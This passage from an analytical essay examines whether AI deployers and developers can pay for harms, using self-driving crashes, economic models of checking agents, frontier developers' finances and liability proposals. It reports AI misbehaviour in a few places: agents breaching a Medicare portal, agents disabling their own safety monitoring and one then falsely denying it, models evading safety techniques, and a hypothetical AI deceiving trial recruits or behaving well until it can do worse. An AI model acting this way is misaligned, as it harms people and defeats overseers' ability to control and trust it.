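Wansley adds in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Taming Unicorns* (2021) that a fund hardly cares whether a startup collapses in scandal or never finds a market, since it loses its money either way. In the example above, too, an accident costs the investors no more than any other failure. Wansley also notes that private companies largely escape short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls and so have a reason to expose misconduct. After the truck maker Nikola went public, a short seller showed that the company had filmed a prototype rolling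 down a hill to make it look as if it were driving. Wansley proposes making it easier for wealthy and institutional investors to trade shares in large private startups.

The law professor Renée Jones makes a similar complaint about large private startups in her recent book, *Untamed Unicorns*. Most startups used to go public within four to seven years, according to Legal Talk Network's *We need to rein in Silicon Valley unicorns, says law prof* (2026), and Jones thinks staying private shields them from oversight.

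Wansley concedes that nobody yet knows whether startups worth over $1 billion misbehave more than public companies do. Theranos had to cancel or correct nearly a million blood tests, but there were more than 600 startups worth that much by 2021, and a few memorable scandals are weak evidence about the rest. Norbäck and colleagues give another reason for doubt, finding that venture-backed startups prefer riskier strategies only under certain conditions.

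Another law professor, Platt, objects to the remedies in University of Kansas School of Law's *'Unicorniphobia' may be a rush to regulate private companies, professor says*, arguing that the proposed rules would not have stopped Theranos or Uber but might have slowed Moderna's work on a COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna is a hand-picked success, and one could find such a company under almost any rules. Still, it would be odd to ignore rare successes on that scale, because the case for experiments depends on them.

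Wansley's remedy also has a gap. A short seller profits from exposing a startup only if the news will cost the startup money. If the startup's victims can't trace the harm to it or can't collect damages, the share price may not fall much.

### Three self-driving car companies

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these arguments because companies had to try them on public roads, where a failure could kill someone who had never agreed to take part.

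In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the collision but never identified her as a pedestrian. The Uber employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Uber had recently reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the employee's inattention and also criticized Uber's procedures for assessing risk and its supervision of the employees in its cars.

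Uber settled with the family within two weeks and stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. Prosecutors charged the employee but not the company. Uber sold its self-driving business to Aurora, another self-driving company, in 2020.

At the time of the crash, Uber resembled the companies Wansley describes in that it was private, backed by venture capital, and losing billions of dollars a year. Cutting the second employee also resembled the small firm's decision to skip human checks. But Uber had billions of dollars in cash and could easily pay damages for a death, so inability to pay doesn't explain the cut. A more plausible reason is that Uber was competing to catch up with Waymo.

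General Motors owned most of Cruise, a robotaxi company, and outside investors owned the rest. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe the cars were. Regulators said Cruise had not at first shown them the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

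General Motors could have paid for a crash like this many times over, so its finances don't explain Cruise's conduct either. A human driver caused the first part of the accident, which might have happened to a careful company too. Much of the damage to the business came from Cruise's silence about the dragging. Cruise had a valuable future to protect, which gave it reason both to drive safely and to hide what had happened.

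Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns most of Waymo, which also has outside investors. Waymo accepts legal responsibility as the operator of its cars, even in cities where Uber manages the fleet, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. In March 2026 Waymo reported that, over 170.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, its cars had 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and Waymo continued to operate.

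Wansley (2023) argues in *Moonshots* that self-driving projects benefit when a public company owns part of the business and commits to it for the long term, private investors are willing to wait for returns, and employees hold shares. Cruise and Waymo both fit this description, yet Cruise closed its robotaxi business after a scandal and Waymo expanded. This kind of ownership may help, but it is clearly not enough to make a project succeed.

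Three companies are too small a sample to settle much, and they differed in technology as well as in management. But all three could have paid for their crashes, and two still made serious mistakes, so wealth doesn't guarantee that a deployer will be careful.

The comparison can't show how a poor company would have behaved, because developing a self-driving car costs billions of dollars. Offering an AI agent doesn't require that kind of money. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) point out in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that a small startup can offer automated legal advice to thousands of people at little cost, and that one systematic error could do those people far more harm than the startup could pay for.

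## Which AI deployers can absorb losses, and how they behave

AI agents are so cheap to deploy that a deployer's size is a poor guide to the harm it could do. The table compares four kinds of deployer. Frontier developers build the most advanced AI models and also run them in their own products and offices. The last column gives the mistake that theory predicts for each kind, which may not be the one these firms make.

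| Deployer | What its owners could lose | Whom it could harm | Predicted mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinly funded startup | A little cash and an uncertain but possibly valuable future | Customers and the people they serve | Too little care |
| Small established business | Its assets, modest future profits and often the owner's livelihood | Mostly its own customers | Too little use, unless the possible harm far exceeds its assets |
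| Bank or hospital | Large assets and a licence | Depositors, patients and people who depend on them | Too little use |
| Frontier developer | Billions of dollars and its place in the race | Potentially anyone | Too little care about rare catastrophes |

### Startups short of time

Investors might value a startup at $30 million when it has only $2 million in cash. If they are right, its owners have $30 million to lose, most of it survival value. In the running example, human checks cut the yearly chance of a ruinous failure by 1.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth $450,000 a year to these owners, so the checks seem worth their $300,000 cost.

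But a startup like this may spend $2 million a year more than it earns. At that rate, its cash would last twelve months without the checks and about ten and a half with them. If losing those seven weeks raises the chance of running out of money by more than about half a percentage point, the owners do better without the checks. The increase could easily be larger for a company that must reach a milestone before its next funding round.

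A higher valuation hardly helps, because it also increases the loss from running out of cash. At a $300 million valuation, the break-even point is still only 1.4 percentage points.

The people at risk may never have heard of the startup. If it sells a billing agent to clinics, a fault could send thousands of patients bills for money they don't owe.

### Small businesses and their suppliers

A dental practice with $2 million in assets is as rich as the startup, but it will probably use AI for smaller jobs. An agent one-tenth the size of the one in the running example would be worth $70,000 a year, and checks would cost $30,000. A severe failure would do $5 million of harm, with the same probabilities as before. If the practice has a survival value of $4 million, its owner expects to lose $50,000 a year by running the agent unchecked and to gain $10,000 by running it with checks. The owner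 therefore chooses the checks, which is also the best choice for society.

An owner who weighed the loss of the practice at twice its monetary value would not use the agent at all, and society would lose the $15,000 a year that a checked agent would have provided. So two firms with the same assets can make opposite mistakes, because one of them could do ten times as much harm and is running out of time.

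Small businesses usually buy AI tools ready-made, and much of the danger may lie in parts of the tool that they cannot inspect. Software suppliers commonly limit what they will pay a business customer if something goes wrong, often to about a year's fees. A business that pays $20,000 a year under such a contract can recover at most about $20,000 from its supplier after a $5 million failure.

A contractual cap on liability reduces a rich supplier's contractual incentive to take care, just as a shortage of money reduces a poor supplier's. If the cap were $20,000 per customer and one fault caused 1,000 customers $5 million of harm each, the supplier would owe $20 million for $5 billion of harm.

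There is a reasonable case for capping a supplier's liability when the customer controls the danger. A supplier cannot see whether a dentist has given an agent access to the practice's bank account, and unlimited liability would raise prices for careful customers to cover losses caused by careless ones. The case is much weaker when the fault lies in the AI model. The cap binds only the people who agreed to it, so an injured third party may still have a claim against the supplier.

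### Who can afford to have the work checked

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that firms of every size may have good financial reasons to leave AI agents unchecked. Computing power keeps making automation cheaper, but checking the results still takes experienced people's time. In the paper's model, a firm automates a task when that costs less than a worker's wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it.

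The cost of checking a task is *wt/S*, where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long mistakes take to come to light, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. Cheaper computing lets firms automate more tasks but doesn't lower *wt/S*, so a growing number of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". They also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer, because AI is taking over the junior work that used to give people experience.

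In the core model, the checking budget is fixed. In an extension, the firm chooses a budget *B* to minimize *C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L*. The first term is what the firm spends on checking. In the second, *L* is the amount of work its agents do, *s(B)* is the share of that work it verifies, and *τ* measures how closely the agents do what people want. The price of liability, *ℓ*, is how much the firm itself pays for unverified failures. If *ℓ* is close to zero, the firm spends as little on checking as it can, even though its failures harm others.

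The firm's wealth can enter this equation through *ℓ*, although it has no term of its own. The $2 million firm can pay only 4% of a $50 million harm, so its *ℓ* is in effect 0.04. Human checks prevent $750,000 of expected harm for $300,000, so they are worth buying only if *ℓ* is above 0.4. A firm reaches that level with $20 million in assets, the same threshold that Shavell's model gives. But *ℓ* can also be low because courts are lenient or victims can't trace the harm, so a firm that skips checks may still be able to pay.

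This is theory, and some of it is unfinished. Catalini and colleagues prove propositions about the core model but only sketch how the firm chooses its budget, leaving the full treatment for a later version.

The following reasoning about rich and poor firms is conjecture. A deployer has to pay for computing and reviewers, and set aside reserves, before it earns anything. Well-funded firms can do this, offer customers guarantees and survive their early failures. Weaker firms end up in niches with little liability or sell their products without warranties. The well-funded firms' advantage may then grow, because firms that check more have fewer failures and can borrow and buy insurance more cheaply.

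This seems plausible where customers bear the harm and can demand a guarantee. It seems less plausible where outsiders bear it, because a weak firm can then charge less and customers have little reason to turn down the cheaper service.

"Low-liability niche" could also mean either work that can do less harm or work whose victims can't prove who hurt them. A startup that gives up medical advice to write advertising copy has moved to the first kind. Moving to the second kind also lowers a startup's liability, but it doesn't make society safer.

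A weaker firm can sometimes rely on an insurer to cover losses. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured agent, after tests that gave insurers an estimate of how often it failed. Catalini and colleagues treat this as a sign that guarantees will become part of the product. One launch is weak evidence for that, but it shows that a seller can offer a guarantee without bearing all the risk itself.

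Using AI to check AI might help weak deployers even more. The $2 million firm would pay up to $30,000 a year for an automatic reviewer that worked as well as the human checks, so if one cost $20,000, even a firm with very little to lose would have reason to buy it. But the reviewer and the agent may miss the same mistakes, especially if they run on similar models.

If the automatic reviewer cut the chance of failure to only 1.5%, instead of 0.5%, a firm that replaced its human reviewers would save $280,000 a year and cause $500,000 more in expected harm. A rich firm could fail to notice this as easily as a poor one, because its records would still show that every action had been reviewed.

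### Banks and hospitals

Regulated firms have less choice over how much checking they do. Catalini and colleagues point out that firms in finance and health care may have to report an AI error to a regulator and could lose their licence. They expect such firms to use AI first for drafting, sorting cases and advising staff, and to let it act alone much later. Firms in lightly regulated markets can release products with less checking and let others bear the early failures.

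Regulation can correct the carelessness of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, but it can also stop good uses of AI by firms that can. In the running example, a bank with $2 billion gains $150,000 a year from the agent after subtracting the cost of checks and expected harm. If audits and paperwork cost more than that without making the agent any safer, the bank will not deploy it.

A large bank can spread compliance costs across many AI agents. If it ran twenty similar agents under one $1 million compliance programme, the cost would be $50,000 per agent. A small clinic might face much of the same paperwork for a single agent and decide not to use it. Rules meant to prevent harm could therefore make small organisations look naturally timid.

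Unlike a bank, a hospital may own valuable buildings and still struggle to meet its payroll. It could eventually pay for most accidents but still be tempted to save money on reviewers now. Its predicted mistake is then closer to that of the firms whose pollution rose before bankruptcy. The hope of a government rescue could also make the largest banks less cautious.

### Could a frontier developer pay $20 billion?

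To test whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, Trout asked whether each could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion. That is the most liability cover a company might get by combining policies. The largest individual policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, appear to cover a few billion dollars each.

In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly absorb losses, as each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the startups probably could not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were harder to judge because they might have been able to find the money. All three have changed a great deal since.

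Anthropic could now easily absorb the $20 billion bill. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the bill would take about a seventh of that. In November, Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold more than $81.3 billion of shares to the public at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026).

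However, Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is six times the money it had available in September and about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the company would need yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If a catastrophe drove customers away, many of these commitments might remain, and victims could have to compete with computing suppliers for the company's remaining assets.

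OpenAI is a less certain case. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 operating loss as $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, figures it treats as reported but not officially filed. OpenAI's investors have therefore already covered one loss as large as the bill in the test, but they did so in the hope of growth, which paying damages would not bring.

In late 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had raised about $11 billion and was struggling to find the rest, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. A $20 billion bill from a disaster would be only 1.6% of the company's value, so OpenAI could cover it by selling a small share of the business if investors were still willing to buy. But raising that much was already hard, and it would be harder in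 the week after a disaster. OpenAI could comfortably absorb the loss only if it already held enough cash.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion by selling its own shares in June 2026. It could probably compensate people harmed by xAI, but they might not be able to force it to. A parent company usually isn't liable for a subsidiary's debts, so whether SpaceX paid would depend on how it had organised its AI business and whether it chose to rescue that business.

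Smaller developers probably still could not cover the bill. In 2025 Imbue, Mistral and Scale AI were valued at between about $1 billion and $13 billion, so even selling the whole company would not have raised enough. The overall result is still more reassuring than in 2025, because the companies with the most widely used models have become much richer.

### Losses beyond what insurers can pay

The $20 billion in the test is an estimate of what a company might be able to insure, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. In the prospectus it published in October 2026 before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at around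 $1.1 trillion, which they also need for every other kind of disaster.

If a failure did $1 trillion of harm, Anthropic's $146.6 billion would cover about 15% of it. Even one of the richest AI companies is therefore judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages) for the accidents that worry people most.

The value shareholders would lose if the company failed makes this less alarming. Shareholders who believe that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion would expect to lose more from its destruction than the victims would lose in a $1 trillion catastrophe. By that reasoning, they should want at least as much care as society does, provided that the catastrophe would destroy the company.

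The prospectus also describes dangers from Anthropic's use of its own models, which write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company warns that misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. It also says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, which may make their behaviour harder to measure. A developer can therefore cause harm by using its models internally, before it releases anything, and the people at risk include users of models that don't exist yet.

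A list of risks in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely those risks are, because companies have good legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, also objects that the filing covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but not to everyone else. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second statement saying who checks their systems and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule the systems. That would be more useful for judging how careful a company is than another estimate of its wealth.

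Anthropic is also an imperfect test of theories about profit-seeking owners. According to the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint most of the board. These arrangements might make the company more careful than it would be if it considered only its share price, but the trust may not use its power to restrain the company.

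### Why competition may matter more

Trout previously argued that inability to pay was the main distortion in the frontier AI industry. Partly because of the $20 billion test, Trout now considers the race for customers at least as important.

A rough calculation supports this. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion delayed a model for more testing and lost 1% of its value to competitors, the delay would cost its owners $15 billion. If the tests reduced the chance of a catastrophe fatal to the company by half a percentage point, they would save the owners an expected $7.5 billion, so the owners would prefer to release the model without them.

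A developer worth $150 billion would make the same choice, because the cost of falling behind and the cost of a catastrophe would both be a tenth as large. More wealth doesn't help when it raises both costs by the same proportion.

The opposite choice may be better for society. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm to outsiders, the tests prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Most of the $15 billion that the owners lose by waiting would go to competitors, so that part isn't a loss to society. If waiting costs users less than $5 billion, the developer should wait.

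Competition can also improve safety. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy, so the company that fixes this problem wins business. Competition does less to prevent rare catastrophes, because a customer may use a dangerous model for years without seeing any sign of the danger. Companies also have less reason to fund safety research because competitors can often copy the results without paying for them.

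Developers show clear signs of competing hard. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. It is harder to show that competition makes developers neglect catastrophic risks. Trout points to stories of companies rushing tests for dangerous abilities or finishing those tests after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on how to control future superhuman AI. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

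These facts suggest neglect, but they don't show what caused it. The survey measures researchers' opinions, which could reflect a low regard for safety work even in an industry with little competition. Some of the companies in the stories were also much poorer then than they are now, so inability to pay could have contributed.

Trout also asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, and doubts that they would. Anthropic now has well over $80 billion in available funds, so the situation is no longer hypothetical. But its revenue, models and competitors have changed at the same time, so any change in its behaviour would be hard to attribute to the money.

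### Serious failures at rich firms

OpenAI's problems with its agents in 2026 are further evidence that money doesn't guarantee safe deployment. The company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

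In two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI could surely have paid for harm on the scale of the Medicare breach, and Uber and Cruise could have paid for their self-driving crashes, so inability to pay is a poor explanation for these incidents. But an incident doesn't prove that a company was careless, because it might take every reasonable precaution and still not understand why its agents behave as they do.

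Counting incidents would not show whether rich deployers are safer than poor ones. OpenAI runs many agents, monitors them closely and has published its findings. A small deployer might have a higher failure rate but appear in no incident list, because nobody there noticed the failures or wanted to report them.

Banks and startups differ in more than money, so comparing how they check their agents wouldn't settle the question either. Banks have regulators, experienced staff and long records of past mistakes, which Catalini and colleagues expect to make checking cheaper. Startups face more pressure to grow quickly. Neither Catalini and colleagues nor Trout separates the effect of being able to pay from the effects of skill, regulation and competition.

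The best studies of pollution solved this problem by finding a legal change that affected how much victims could collect and little else. Anthropic's share sale was large and sudden, but it also gave the company public shareholders and a share price to protect. If the company became more careful afterwards, it would be unclear whether the money was the reason. A court ruling that made parent companies liable for their AI subsidiaries would be a better test, especially if it applied only in some places.

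## Liability rules when the deployer cannot pay

Raising the damages owed after a failure, the simplest remedy for careless deployment, has no effect on a firm that already can't pay them. The $2 million firm in the running example loses $2 million whether a court awards $50 million or $100 million, so it still runs its agent without human checks.

Higher damages can change what firms that can pay do, sometimes for the worse. If the law doubled damages under strict liability, the $2 billion firm would expect to pay $500,000 a year in damages even with checks, and the checks cost another $300,000. The agent is worth $700,000 a year, so the firm would give it up, and society would lose $150,000 a year. Any award above $80 million would have this effect. The small firm might then take over its customers and serve them with an unchecked agent.

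A negligence rule would not hold a careful firm liable, provided that courts could recognise proper care. But when a firm can't pay, the money has to come from another source, or the law has to intervene before harm occurs.

### Making the developer pay

Suppose the law made the developer of an AI agent pay whatever the deployer couldn't. After a $50 million failure, the small firm would pay its $2 million and the developer would owe the other $48 million. The developer would expect this liability to cost it $960,000 a year if the firm ran the agent unchecked and $240,000 if the firm used checks, and would presumably add that cost to its price. The table shows what the small firm could then expect each year.

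| | Without checks | With checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the agent | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Cost of checks | $0 | $300,000 |
| Firm's own expected damages | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer's surcharge | $960,000 | $240,000 |
| Left for the firm | −$300,000 | $150,000 |

The firm now does best by paying for checks, and its profit equals society's gain. The $2 billion firm would pay no surcharge, because it could cover a $50 million failure itself.

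All this assumes that the developer can tell whether a customer uses checks. If it can't, it has to charge every small customer the same price. At a price of $240,000, the small firm would skip the checks and keep $420,000 a year, while the developer would lose $720,000 a year. At $960,000, the agent would cost more than it was worth. So the developer would refuse to supply small firms, much as the suppliers of implant materials did. Society is better off without unchecked agents, but it would also lose the benefit of agents at small firms that would have used checks. Inspecting a customer is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $150,000 a year.

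How much a developer can see and control depends on how it supplies the model. If it runs the agent on its own servers, it can log every action, build in an approval step and suspend customers who turn that step off, though it still may not know whether reviewers read what they approve. If another company builds the agent and only buys access to the model, the developer sees the requests but may know little about the product. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't stop them.

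Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an openly released American model. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, the firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the developer's is unsettled. Making the developer pay wouldn't lead it to supervise the chatbot, which it has no means of doing, but might lead it to test the model more before release or to withhold it. Withholding the model would also deny it to people who would use it safely.

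The developer might not be able to pay either. If it had 1,000 small customers who all used checks, and their failures were unrelated, it could expect about five failures a year, costing $240 million in total. But if one flaw caused a failure at all 1,000 customers at once, the developer would owe $48 billion.

### Parent companies and shareholders

A parent company can usually keep a deployer careful more easily than a developer can, because it can read its subsidiary's accounts and replace its managers. If parents had to pay their subsidiaries' unpaid damages, the $2 billion firm would no longer gain anything by moving its agent into a subsidiary with $2 million. Parents seem to respond to such liability, since Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries polluted more after the *Bestfoods* ruling protected their parents from it.

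That ruling also gives even a parent that knows a lot about safety a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions, because the parent can be liable if it runs the polluting plant itself. A rule based on ownership would remove that incentive, but the parent could then sell the risky business to an independent firm with few assets, or hire such a firm to run the agent.

If a startup has no parent company, Hansmann and Kraakman would make each shareholder pay part of its unpaid damages, in proportion to their shares. If the $2 million firm caused $50 million in damages, someone who owned 1% of it would owe $480,000, which is 1% of the $48 million the firm couldn't pay. Shareholders wouldn't have to cover for others who were broke or living abroad, so they wouldn't need to investigate one another's wealth.

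Shareholders' bills for unpaid harm could be smaller than their stakes at a very large company but larger at a startup. Suppose Anthropic did $1 trillion of harm and could pay only $146.6 billion of it. A shareholder with $10,000 of its shares, at the November valuation of $1.5 trillion, would owe about $5,700 on top of losing the shares. If a startup valued at $30 million left $48 million unpaid, the holder of a $10,000 stake would owe $16,000.

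The rule could work even if the founder had no money. Suppose a founder owned 60% of the $2 million firm and a wealthy fund owned the rest. The founder would owe $28.8 million of the unpaid damages, most of which the victims would never collect. But the fund would owe $19.2 million. With the firm's own $2 million, the owners would have $21.2 million at stake, just enough to make checks worth buying.

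The fund could avoid Hansmann and Kraakman's rule by holding its shares through a shell company with no other assets, so the rule would have to reach the investors behind the shell. Shares in dangerous companies might also end up with people whom courts can't reach. These objections seem to me more serious than the worry about discouraging experiments, because the rule applies only to torts. Investors in a startup that failed without hurting anyone would still lose only what they had put in.

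### Penalties for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, so that strict liability applies. But Weil accepts that strict liability stops working once the harm exceeds what a company and its insurers can pay.

Weil proposes charging companies before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim needs as compensation. A court would award them when an AI system caused harm that the company could pay for, but in a way that suggested the system could easily have caused a catastrophe. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The drug company would pay for their injuries and also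 for the risk it took by using a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

Suppose the small firm's agent in the running example has 50 near misses for every $50 million failure. The near misses do almost no damage, but they have the same causes as the severe failures, and human checks prevent both equally well. A severe failure leaves $48 million of harm unpaid, so a court would add a fiftieth of that, $960,000, in punitive damages for each near miss. An unchecked agent would have about one near miss a year and a checked agent one every four years. The firm would expect to pay $960,000 a year in punitive damages without checks and $240,000 with them, the same sums as the developer's surcharges, so it would use checks.

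However, the firm could pay the penalty for at most two near misses. If there were only ten near misses for every severe failure, the penalty would have to be $4.8 million, and the firm couldn't pay it even once. So the method can work on firms with few assets only if near misses are common, and it can't work on firms with no assets.

Weil gives the same condition for catastrophes. Punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times as large as a company could insure if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. If a company could insure itself for $20 billion, punitive damages could address a $1 trillion catastrophe only if there were at least 50 warning shots for each one.

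Nobody knows how many warning incidents would come before a catastrophe. Weil points out that an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse, in which case there might be no warning. Courts would also have to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen. In the United States, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Nearly all of a catastrophe's victims would be outside the case, so Weil's proposal may need legislation.

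Weil's penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. A near miss that hurts nobody may leave no one to sue, and the company may be the only one that knows about it. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) similarly reports that in November 2026, White House officials told federal agencies that the threat of regulatory action was discouraging companies from sharing information, and urged the agencies to limit that threat for at least a year. Weil's penalties would instead increase the legal risk of disclosure, so they would probably need to come with a duty to report near misses and a heavier penalty for concealing them.

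### Making rivals pay

When an American insurance company fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders with money from the surviving insurers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the same arrangement for the companies that build the most advanced AI. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest, with the riskier companies paying more.

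If each company had to pay for the others' mistakes, victims would clearly be more likely to be compensated. It is less clear that the companies would be more careful, because the one that caused the catastrophe would still lose no more than its own assets. The added pressure to be careful would have to come from its rivals. Friedman expects the companies to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits.

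Friedman's proposal doesn't cover small deployers, but an example with them makes the incentives easy to see. Suppose 100 firms like the $2 million firm shared one another's unpaid damages equally. A firm that spent $300,000 on checks would save itself only $30,000 a year, as before, and save each of the other 99 about $7,300. No firm would buy checks for its own benefit, but if all 100 bought them, each would be $450,000 a year better off. The firms would therefore have a strong reason to set up inspections and punish any firm that skipped the checks. If they couldn't see whether the others had bought checks, sharing the damages wouldn't lead them to buy any.

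Frontier developers are in a better position to monitor one another than 100 small firms. If five companies shared liability and one could not pay, each of the other four would cover about a quarter of the shortfall. Their engineers also understand the technology better than most regulators do. But these companies guard their methods closely, and one might reasonably refuse to let a competitor's inspectors look at its next model.

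Deployers who meet to agree on safety measures could also agree to raise prices, or to set standards that newcomers couldn't afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. I would want that exemption to be narrow, because deployers would probably behave much like nuclear plant owners, who inspected one another quite strictly but also helped keep embarrassing information out of court.

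Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These mostly measure company size, so a company could lower its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more carefully, unless the formula also counted audit results.

Friedman takes seriously the worry that companies would grow careless if they expected rivals to pay. The simplest solution is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has used up everything it has, so its owners lose as much as they would today. Friedman is less sure this is wise, because the failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology. The law could instead let the company survive and repay its rivals over time. That would allow the research to continue, but it would also give owners more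 hope of keeping their company after a disaster.

After an AI catastrophe, investors might well sell shares in every AI company, so the surviving companies would have to pay just when raising money was hardest.

### Testing before release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a setting in which nobody knows in advance how much harm an algorithm will do to outsiders. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best outcome. But if testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to that outcome, even when developers have limited liability.

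An example of my own, which ignores human checks, suggests one reason why liability works here but works so badly on the $2 million firm. Suppose one agent in 25 has a flaw that gives it a 50% chance of causing a $50 million failure each year, and the others never fail. The average risk is 2%, as in the running example. The small firm doesn't know whether its agent has the flaw, so it expects to lose $40,000 a year and deploys the agent.

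If a test reveals the flaw, the firm knows it has an even chance of losing its entire $2 million. Its expected loss of $1 million a year exceeds the $700,000 the agent is worth, so the $2 million at stake is enough to make the firm give up the agent.

If the test costs $20,000, though, the firm wouldn't run it unless the law required it. The firm would gain $300,000 one time in 25, so the test is worth only $12,000 to it. The test is worth $972,000 to society because it stops a flawed agent that would do $25 million of expected harm a year.

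Testing without liability would also fail, because a firm that owed nothing would release the agent regardless of the test result. Even together, they fail if the firm is too poor or the test result is too vague. If the flaw caused a failure only 20% of the time, the small firm would expect to lose $400,000 and would deploy an agent it knew was dangerous. A regulator would then need the power to stop the deployment. How well the combination works for AI therefore depends on whether tests can produce clear results about rare failures, and currently they often can't.

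### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were careful. A person injured by a bankrupt deployer's AI system may therefore be able to claim from the developer instead.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property and data that they don't use purely for work. If an agent's mistake stopped a thousand small businesses from trading, they couldn't recover their lost income this way. The product must also be defective. In the running example, the only problem is that the deployer didn't hire anyone to check the agent, and that doesn't make an agent defective if it performs as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

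The Directive offers small software makers some protection, though not from victims' claims. Normally, a manufacturer that pays for harm from a faulty component can recover the money from the component's maker. If the component is software from a small company, the manufacturer can agree by contract to give up that right. Suppose a carmaker makes this promise to a startup that supplies its driving software. People injured in a crash could still sue both companies, but the carmaker could not make the startup reimburse it.

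This seems a sensible way to deal with a supplier that couldn't have paid anyway. The carmaker has a reason to test the software before installing it, and probably has the engineers to do so. It works less well when the larger company can't judge what it is buying, because the startup would have less to fear from its own mistakes and nobody else would be checking for them.

The Directive also allows, but does not require, EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims when the company responsible is insolvent. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew, would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but it would not have helped victims collect damages from a firm that could not pay.

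### American proposals

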